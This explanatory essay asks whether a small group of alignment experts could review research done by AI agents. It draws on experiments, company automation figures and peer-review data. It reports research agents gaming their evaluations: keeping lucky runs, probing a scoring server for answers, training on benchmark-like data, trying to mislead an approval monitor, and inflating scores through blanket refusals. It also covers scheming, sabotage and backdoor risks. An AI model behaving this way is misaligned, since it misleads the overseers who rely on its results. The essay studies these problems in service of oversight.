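# Can a small group of human alignment experts oversee automated research?

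## What does it mean for a few experts to oversee automated research?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on testing whether they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, now do part of the work, as they do in AI research generally. Automated research is research in which these agents propose, run or interpret experiments with limited human direction.

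A company that uses automated research to decide whether a new model is safe needs to tell sound results from results that only look sound. One proposal is to have a small group of highly skilled alignment researchers review the research and decide which of it the company should trust. Supporters argue that judging research takes less labour than producing it, so a few people might keep up with a great deal of machine work. How plausible this is depends on the kind of research, how much of it the group reads, and which mistakes the group has to catch.

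### Kinds of alignment work

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides alignment work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work on particular systems. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once someone has decided what to aim for. For instance, an agent might test which of several training methods raises a model's score on an honesty benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule). Conceptual research works out what to aim for and how to measure it, such as what an honesty benchmark should contain. Direct work makes a particular system safer, for example by searching a model's training data before release for examples that teach bad habits. Cotton-Barratt thinks of empirical research as science and direct work as engineering.

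Benchmark design counts as conceptual work in this division, which may surprise people in the field, since the same researchers often design the benchmark and run the experiments, and the design is often the hardest part. Cotton-Barratt separates the two because agents could take over the rest of the experimental work without taking over benchmark design. Experiments need much the same skills as research on making AI more capable, so they will be automated anyway, while conceptual work has no verifiable signal of progress for an agent to train on. A review group can therefore expect a large number of experiments well before it gets comparable help in deciding what they should measure.

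The experimental side of automated research is already well advanced. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five agents to work on ten known failures, one at a time. One was sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's stated belief. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Humans chose the benchmarks, but they could not have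 inspected all the methods by rerunning them, so each agent had to write a short paper on its method before training began.

Good benchmarks turned this into what alignment researchers call a crisp task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines crisp tasks as those with clear criteria of success, on which experts reliably agree. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Tasks fall on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, and fuzziness alone does not make a task hard to check. Nearly everybody can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, for example, though few could write down the rule. Fuzzy tasks become hard to check when human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

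Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think alignment research contains many of these. Researchers want to know whether a model will act against its developers' intentions when the stakes are real, but they cannot safely put it in that position. Instead, they measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the network, and judge how much they can infer from them. Tasks that look well defined also require such judgements. For example, an agent that attacks a model to expose bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to build and how to interpret the transcript.

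All of this evidence feeds into an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of how likely an AI system is to be safe. For Bowkis and colleagues, this is the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They want the estimate to be calibrated, meaning that among many systems rated 95% likely to be safe, about 95% should turn out to be safe. The assessment might be a structured safety case, a company's risk report or one person's judgement.

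Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the part on automated research and development, with access to a private version and much other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two groups of specialists had much of the same evidence and agreed on the risk, yet they interpreted the warning sign differently, as tends to happen with fuzzy tasks.

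### How far automation has gone

Most of the numbers on automation come from the companies themselves, and they count quite different things.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Lines of code measure only quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated a fourfold rise in output, and Anthropic suspects that this too was somewhat high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times the code would imply for a researcher's whole output, given that coding is only part of the job. Every model Kwa tried gave a factor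 above two, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but some colleagues at METR dispute the modelling. The Anthropic article also says that human code review has become a new bottleneck, which may matter more for the question of oversight.

Anthropic's second figure is the share of its model-development work that Claude "leads", which rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, the grade just below full autonomy. More than 90% of the work reached at least the grade of collaboration, and none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic announced the figure in September along with its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method.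 Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The grades come from Anthropic's own model and don't measure whether the work was correct. They also cover model development as a whole, of which alignment research is only a part.

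OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation, as of mid-August. Before June, the agents' total was still below the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio equals 24.8 hours of agent runtime per eight-hour human day, added up over agents that run in parallel and the further agents they start. Six hours an agent spends on a dead end add as much to the total as six hours that lead to a finding. OpenAI also says that it now has an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention.

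Hours, lines of code and shares of tasks do not show whether research is moving faster. METR spent eleven weeks studying that question at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company is improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check all of the reasoning.

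A doubling of overall progress would mean that individual researchers have sped up by far more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both computing power and methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to around ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra treats this as a rough model, though Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about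 twelve times.

Most of this evidence concerns AI research in general. The evidence for alignment research comes from individual demonstrations, such as the one by Chen and colleagues. In another, which Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, at a cost of roughly $18,000 in computing, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The division of work is similar at OpenAI, where staff set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. The proposed review group would thus do a job that people at these companies already do, but with fewer people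 and much more material.

### Three versions of the proposal

People who say that a few experts could oversee automated research may have very different jobs in mind.

The most demanding version is full reading, in which agents do the work but the experts read every experiment, dataset and argument on which a safety decision rests. No result counts as evidence until a member of the group has worked through it. This fits best with the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, in which agents run experiments and build tests while humans set the targets and assemble the safety assessment. Somebody still has to decide which results matter, and a result that the group wrongly dismisses as minor gets no expert reading.

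Sampling takes less of the experts' time. AI systems check all of the work, and the experts read a sample of it plus whatever the AI checkers flag. Anthropic already monitors its agents in roughly this way. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and human reviewers receive the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. The system checks what agents did on the company's computers, not whether their findings are true, but a review group could check research in a similar way. Chen and colleagues partly did this. They used one AI monitor to check the code of every proposed method for forbidden shortcuts, and another to reject methods whose code differed materially from the written description. If the AI checkers do not recognise a kind of error, the experts will see it only if it happens to be in their sample.

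In the third version, steering, the experts set research directions at the start and judge the safety assessment at the end. Agents do everything in between, including choosing metrics and checking one another's results. Bowkis and colleagues expect something like this at a later stage of automation, and they compare the humans to a funding body reviewing a grant's results. By then agents would increasingly write the safety assessments too, and these might gradually come to use concepts that humans do not know. Steering requires the least reading from the experts, but their judgements are the hardest because they must assess work that they have mostly not seen.

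A company could mix these, for example by having the group read conceptual work in full and sample the experiments. It could also shift from one to another without anyone deciding to, as the amount of research grows and the group stays the same size. Evidence that one approach works may not apply to another. A test showing that experts find most of the mistakes in a paper they read closely supports full reading, but it is only weak evidence that they can judge a safety assessment based on a thousand papers they have not read.

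### What "suffices" means

A small group of experts is enough if it catches the errors that could lead to a dangerous system being released, and does so before the release. It can miss every error that wouldn't change a decision, and such errors are common in published research.

The most important words here are "before release". Other sciences can discover their mistakes late without causing harm. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905, but the delay did physics no harm. Bowkis and colleagues, who use this example, argue that alignment researchers can't safely learn from mistakes this way, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead people to use a misaligned system before anyone notices the error.

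Release has to include use inside the company, because in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each new model joins the workforce that assesses its successor. An error that gets through one assessment can then affect the next, even if the public never uses the model.

The dangerous error may also lie outside any single piece of work. Ten papers can each be sound within their stated limits and still mislead if they all depend on the same untested assumption. A group that checks papers one by one, however well, would approve all ten.

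The standard concerns the case where the company wrongly believes that it has made a model safe. Honest mistakes alone can lead to this, although deliberate sabotage by agents would be a harder test. If the research produces no solution and everybody knows it, the company can hold the model back, and the review group has still done its job.

A group could meet the standard by rejecting everything, but no company would keep such a group for long. In practice, the experts also have to approve sound work, and do it fast enough that developers whose agents run day and night will tolerate the wait.

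## Why might a few experts be enough?

The argument for a small review group goes back to Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) proposed that people judge the work of an AI system that is good enough at alignment research, rather than solve alignment themselves. He claimed that judging the research would be a lot easier than doing it.

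### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Leike gives examples of work that is easier to judge than to do. Football fans who could never play professionally can see which team is winning, and shoppers can compare smartphones that they could not build. Managers spend much less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and if their assessments were worthless, promotions and firings would be random. Computer scientists formalize the idea with NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most of them believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. A completed sudoku, for instance, takes a minute or two to check, but filling one in can take an hour.

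The example closest to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to produce and 12 hours to review (four reviews of three hours each), a ratio of more than 80 to 1. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. If the 80-to-1 ratio held for automated research, ten reviewers could keep up with the output of about 800 researchers.

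The 77% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, two committees that decide at random will agree on 62.5% of them, mostly because both reject the paper. The NeurIPS committees did better than that, but they could have agreed and both been wrong. Leike grants that none of these examples proves the point for alignment research, and that some tasks are easier to do than to evaluate. For example, writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is forged.

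Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that people can check the most important work. He argues that a system more capable than its reviewers will consider options they would never think of, so they cannot predict the consequences of its proposals by reading them. He also argues that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a misaligned system could do irreversible harm. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agrees about the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he rejects the further claim that earlier experiments and failures teach nothing about alignment. If Christiano is right, a review group can practise on weaker systems, where its mistakes come to light without causing a disaster.

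Christiano does share one of the pessimists' worries. Researchers in other fields mostly pick problems they have a good chance of solving, but alignment researchers picked theirs because it is important, and nobody has shown that it is tractable. This weakens the comparison with NeurIPS, where researchers can choose questions that suit the available methods.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, raised a different objection when Leike published an early version of the plan in March 2022. He argued that agents that produce whatever looks promising to a human reviewer will also learn to produce work that fools the reviewer. Of all the ten-page alignment proposals that would convince a given person, he expected only a tiny fraction to work, because working is a demanding extra condition. Christiano replied that the same reasoning would count equally against proposals by human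 researchers, and that a better comparison is delegating to capable people who do not care about the result. Such people would find it easier to fool a hurried reviewer than to do good work, but if well-informed critics spend a long time looking for flaws, fooling them soon becomes harder than doing the work properly.

In Christiano's reply, the answer depends on how long the reviewers spend on each piece of work, and a small group has little time. But Leike pointed out in the same discussion that the group can reject a lot of good work, because agents can produce more for the price of computing. It only has to avoid accepting bad work. Even so, Leike thought it unlikely that people could do this without help. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike suggests having another model point out possible bugs in code, since confirming a bug is much easier than finding it.

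Wentworth (2024) returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared to Christiano*, claiming that most goods in an ordinary house are worse than they need to be in ways the buyer does not notice. For example, a desk, chair and screen might force the neck into an awkward angle, but the neck only hurts hours later and the owner may never work out why. People who delegate alignment research would be in the same position as the buyer, because they do not know what to look for.

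Several readers replied that Wentworth had changed the claim. Leike and Christiano say that evaluation is easier than generation, not that it is easy, and checking whether a chair is comfortable is still easier than building one. Wentworth answered that if an AI system's safety depends on even one property that people cannot verify, they cannot safely delegate the work of making it safe.

Leike has the stronger argument about labour. Reviewing research almost certainly takes less time than doing it, which is why a small group is conceivable. But a review that takes a hundredth of the time can still miss the one flaw that matters, so the difference in labour does not show that the review is good enough. If, as Wentworth argues, buyers choose badly because they don't know what to look for, one remedy is to choose reviewers who know as much about that as anyone, and there are few such people.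 In favour of delegation, Leike and Christiano also both stress that if nobody can tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one, human researchers are in trouble even without automation, because whoever finds a solution will be unable to convince anyone else to use it.

### Research that experiments can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest cases, which Carlsmith calls "number-go-up", they only check whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, experiments and formal proofs don't help much, so people have to rely on thinking about the question. People working in those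 two fields rarely reach a consensus.

Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research resembles normal science. An experiment might test whether a training method makes a model more honest, or whether a monitor catches an agent that misbehaves. Since people have a good record of judging normal science, Carlsmith expects them to judge this part of alignment research well too, though less easily than they can check whether a score went up.

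Carlsmith draws the line between empirical and conceptual research a little differently from Cotton-Barratt, who counts benchmark design as conceptual. Carlsmith calls research conceptual if only thinking can show that it is wrong. Designing an experiment takes plenty of conceptual thought, but the results can reveal a bad design. Researchers can partly test a benchmark for honesty in this way, by checking whether models that score well on it also behave honestly in new situations. It is harder to test whether those situations resemble the ones that matter.

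The distinction suggests that agents could first do a lot of empirical research on evaluation itself, such as testing whether AI assistance makes reviewers more accurate or whether a method detects scheming. Reviewers could then use the results when evaluating conceptual work. They would still need to know the subject. Carlsmith doubts that average workers from an online crowdsourcing platform could evaluate new string theory research, even with AI assistance. A few physicists would be a better choice, and presumably a few alignment experts would be a better choice for alignment research.

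Carlsmith develops most of this argument for AI systems that make honest mistakes. A scheming system might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas, so reviewers would need much higher standards. Leike makes a similar exception. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick could read the training code carefully and still approve it. Rewriting suspicious code from scratch might even be safer, in which case evaluating the code would no longer take less work than writing it.

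### Why cheap execution favours senior researchers

If agents run the experiments, people who are good at choosing which ones to run become more valuable. David Africa, an alignment researcher, makes this argument in the March 2026 essay *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* Africa expects automation to come first for tasks with clear specifications, quick feedback, plenty of training data and results that are easy to check, especially if the tasks draw on only one field.

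Carrying out a specified experiment has all these advantages, and Africa expected agents to take over almost all such work within six to twelve months. Open-ended technical work, such as adapting a known technique to a new problem, would take longer. Formalisation, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question, would be harder still to automate. An example is defining deceptive alignment well enough that someone could write a test for it and trust the result. Africa expected AI to make researchers roughly twice as productive at formalisation, with no larger change within 18 months. Strategic judgement, such as deciding which research directions matter or how far a body of evidence supports trusting a model, would be automated last.

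Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for people to implement experiments and invest in senior researchers with good judgement and in tools that let them direct more work. Africa acknowledges that the evidence is thin. There were no good benchmarks for formalisation, and the main reason to think strategic judgement will resist automation was that nobody had claimed to automate it.

The argument supports part of the case for a small group. If senior researchers no longer have to wait for junior colleagues to write code, a handful of them can direct far more research than before. But that doesn't show a handful is enough. When an input becomes more valuable, an organisation usually wants more of it, and Africa, with low confidence, recommends hiring a great many people with good judgement. Choosing research directions well may also be the wrong skill, since someone who excels at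 it could be careless about errors in the results. Tests of individual judgement would have to measure both.

Africa also suggests that strategic judgement could matter less if a safety assessment can combine several independent lines of evidence, each of which people can check. A reviewer would then mostly have to weigh ordinary technical results. Africa attributes this hope to Carlsmith. If assessments can't do this, a few people will have to make difficult judgements that no experiment can settle.

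### Two researchers against nine agents

Leike later worked on Anthropic's April experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for humans, who will one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

Wen and colleagues chose the problem because it has a clear measure of success, the performance gap recovered. This is the strong model's improvement over its weak teacher, divided by the improvement it would show if trained on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 75% with only the weak teacher's help has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

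The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of combined work. The comparison is lopsided because the humans were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent their own. The agents could also, in effect, practise on the test, because they could submit as many predictions on its questions as they liked and see the score each time.

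The methods' results on new kinds of task give a fairer indication. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline for coding. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on coding.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On the coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs against tests. Others tried many random starting points for training, kept the luckiest result and built the next round on it. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by submitting the same predictions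 twice with one answer changed and checking which version scored higher.

None of the authors had predicted any of this. When they patched the set-up, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on harder questions did not expose all the shortcuts, because some of the patterns the agents exploited also appeared in those questions. Anthropic says the team detected the hacks and disqualified the entries. The team also moved the search to the chat data, which was harder to game, and kept the maths and coding problems for testing finished methods.

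Wen and colleagues report that they spend far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would need to propose them. This is encouraging for a review group and directly supports Leike's claim, though the evidence comes from Leike's own team and includes no timings. Wen and colleagues also expect the ease of checking to change, since agents' ideas may eventually become too hard for people to follow if the agents learn only from scores.

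The team then tried one of the methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report calls it one of the top ideas and gives it a score of 0.78, so it was probably not the one that had reached 0.97. The researchers suspect the method failed because they used a simple way of reading the model's preferences. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with. Reviewers who approved the method because it worked in the original experiment would have been wrong to expect the same result at full scale.

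### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The August experiment covered more problems and had a larger human comparison. The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), has a narrower title than the blog version, where the claim was that agents could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures.

The agents worked on small open models of two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together before taking a root, so a method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets a total of zero. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability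 to follow instructions. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

The human comparison used 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

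On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The human figure is the average for proposals from six researchers, while the agents' figure is for their best methods. The agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal. The humans were also at a severe disadvantage under the scoring rule because they couldn't test their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero, and a researcher who could have seen one benchmark getting worse might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues therefore see the results as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would find promising methods and people would refine them. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than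 their sample.

After the run, an AI monitor checked the record of every attempt for cheating, including the agents' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, then reviewed the suspicious cases in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it used training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods before training. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none is among the methods the paper reports.

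These figures include only the cheating that the monitor recognised. Chen and colleagues think the monitor caught most cases because the agents tended to write down their intentions, but they warn that an agent trying harder to hide could manipulate the evaluation. Agents from other companies also game their scores. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents trained models to do well on various benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max gamed a benchmark that tests the use of software tools with three of the four models it trained, even though the agents in the study generally showed that they knew the rules against using test data.

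In a final test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is the most relevant to the plan of having each model help align its successor. But the 65% was measured with Petri, an automated audit that puts models into invented scenarios, and Sonnet 5 was optimising its Petri score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

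### What people still had to judge

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role a human had played in the April experiment (*Import AI 454*, 2026). In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues tested how much that role mattered by comparing 30 runs that started from human researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. When the researchers gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), the agents converged on similar methods after about 20 attempts.

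This seems to count against Africa's view that good research direction is becoming more valuable, at least where good benchmarks exist. In April, however, the agents made much more progress when each had a different starting point, even a vague one. Without that, they soon settled on similar ideas. A few people can supply starting points for many agents, so this result doesn't rule out oversight by a small group.

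The choice of benchmarks made a much greater difference. Chen and colleagues ran one team of agents with a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model slightly worse on the other (minus 12%). Three larger teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also made large gains on it, but on average almost none on benchmarks they had not seen. Some of their rejected methods raised the score by making the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. Agents that optimised several benchmarks at once had less of this problem, but people had to know that one benchmark would be too few.

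Chen and colleagues also had to check the benchmarks. Before accepting one, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 responses from a model to see whether the labels were right and whether the test brought out the failure. They needed at least four benchmarks, or parts of benchmarks, for each of ten failures, so there were roughly 2,000 items to read. A few people could read that many in a week or two, and their choices of benchmarks determined what counted as success for all 1,601 methods. This is the best evidence in either experiment that a small group can have a large effect on automated research.

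It also shows how much depends on those choices. The check on general ability was too coarse to detect a fall of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods passed it, although they all made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues found this by looking at the underlying numbers and reported it.

A method's benchmark score can also keep rising without the model getting safer. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit on a range of methods, from the worst-ranked to the best. On deception, a method near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, where lower is safer. On prompt injection, the winner was only slightly better than the middle. They tested too few methods to tell whether the benchmarks had stopped being informative or the small models had reached their limit. A review group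 that saw only the ranking would not know there was a problem to investigate.

Both experiments measured how well agents do research, not how well people review it. The authors caught some hacks, but nobody planted errors to test them, so it is unknown how many they missed. It was also mostly the scores that separated good methods from bad ones. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about research without such scores, where experts would miss some errors even when reading carefully.

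Leike's argument is therefore strongest where people can agree on a measure and use it to sort through thousands of attempts. Choosing the measure is closer to conceptual research, which Carlsmith thinks people judge least well. Wen and colleagues similarly expect the design of evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Agents cannot optimise against a failure that nobody measures, so the reviewers would have to notice for themselves that a benchmark was missing.

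## How much research can one skilled reviewer check?

A reviewer can fall behind because there is too much to read or because each check takes too long, and one who keeps up can still miss errors. These problems need different remedies. Shorter summaries reduce the reading, for instance, but they don't help someone who reads a flawed paper closely and misses the flaw. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, makes a similar distinction. Among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, it lists limited attention and throughput separately from limited expertise.

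### A trillion tokens a day

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, compares how much a company's research agents might write with how much its staff could read. If 10,000 agents each produced 1,000 tokens a second, they would produce 864 billion tokens a day, which Lermen rounds to a trillion. (A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) If 1,000 full-time researchers did nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, they would average about 86 million words a day, or roughly 100 million. By these rounded figures, the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read.

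Lermen counts tokens as if they were words, but converting them only lowers the ratio to about 7,500. With ten readers instead of a thousand, it would be about 750,000. A single agent writing without a break at this speed would produce as much text as 750 people could read. Lermen also expects the gap to grow. The world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, and if the number of agents grows at the same rate, by 2030 they will write a million times as much as the thousand researchers can read.

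The assumed speed is generous, since agents spend part of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Lermen answers that a company would give the idle computing power to other agents. Even if the agents wrote a hundredth as much, a thousand people could read only about one word in 75.

The estimate is a much weaker measure of what a review group has to check. Most of those tokens would be abandoned ideas, earlier drafts of code and reasoning about what to try next. Nobody reads all of a human researcher's notes before trusting a paper either. A reviewer needs to check the research's claims and the evidence that would show them to be wrong. In Anthropic's April experiment, nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours. At Lermen's speed, they would have written almost three billion tokens, which ten people would need about seven years to read. The experiment produced a handful of training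 methods with scores, which the researchers found much quicker to check than to invent.

The difficulty for a reviewer is knowing which evidence is decisive. When agents in that experiment kept the luckiest of many training runs, the winning method's code and final score could look normal. The evidence against the method was the number of failed attempts, which a reviewer would find only in the record of discarded work.

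Decisive evidence can also be very short. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that outside auditors question researchers about work that AI did for them, and illustrates this with an invented case. A team has built software that trains many versions of a model and automatically forwards the one with the best combined score. The team lead explains the design correctly but mistakenly says that the ranking excludes training runs that stop early. The code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so one of these runs could win partly on scores for tests that were never run. A reviewer could confirm this within minutes, but would first have to think to ask about it.

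Lermen concludes that something has to compress the agents' output by a factor of nearly 10,000 before people see it. That is probably right for the output as a whole, and it means that reviewers depend on whatever does the compressing, such as a sampling rule or another AI system. But a group that knows which claims matter needs to read far fewer than a trillion tokens, and is more likely to run out of time for checking those claims than for reading.

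### Hours per paper

The best measurements of how long experts spend on a piece of research come from peer review. In *Scientific sinkhole* (2023), a survey of journal reviewers, the median was about four hours for a first review, with the middle half taking between three and six, and two hours for a revised version. Leike estimated three hours for the NeurIPS conference. Austrian social scientists reported an average of 7.35 hours in the survey behind *The political economy of academic publishing*. Reviewers spend longer at The Unjournal, which commissions detailed public evaluations of research. Their median was eight hours, with a range from 3 to 32, according to Reinstein's *Inside The Unjournal* (2025).

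At these speeds, a person who reviewed for 40 hours a week could check ten papers at four hours each, or five at eight hours each. Ten such reviewers could check 50 to 100 papers a week, or about a dozen if every paper needed the 32 hours that the slowest Unjournal evaluation took.

Hardly anyone reviews at that pace now. Bogner and Verdecchia (2026), in *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, surveyed 120 reviewers and estimated that each writes 25 to 32 reviews a year, which a full-time reviewer could finish in three to six weeks. High workload was a main obstacle to writing better reviews for 110 of them, and 82 said other people's reviews of the same papers were often shallow or very short. These are academics who fit reviewing around their other work, so a full-time group should do better. But 64 of the surveyed reviewers said they often had to review papers too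 far from their expertise, and a small group would find that harder to avoid.

Peer reviewers may also spend less time on a paper than a proper check needs. To decide whether to trust a safety result, a reviewer might have to check the data and rerun the analysis, which peer reviewers usually don't do. The reviewer might also have to read the code, and a common rule of thumb among software engineers is to read no more than a few hundred lines an hour. At 400 lines an hour, the 2,000 lines behind a modest experiment would take five hours, on top of the time for the paper.

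How much a group can cover therefore depends heavily on what it decides to check. In Anthropic's August experiment, agents made 1,601 attempts at mitigating ten alignment failures. Reviewing every attempt for four hours would take 6,400 hours, or 16 weeks for a group of ten. Reviewing only the ten winning methods would take one person a week at four hours each, or two weeks at eight. A small group could easily do the second, but the review would miss any better method that the scores had ranked too low.

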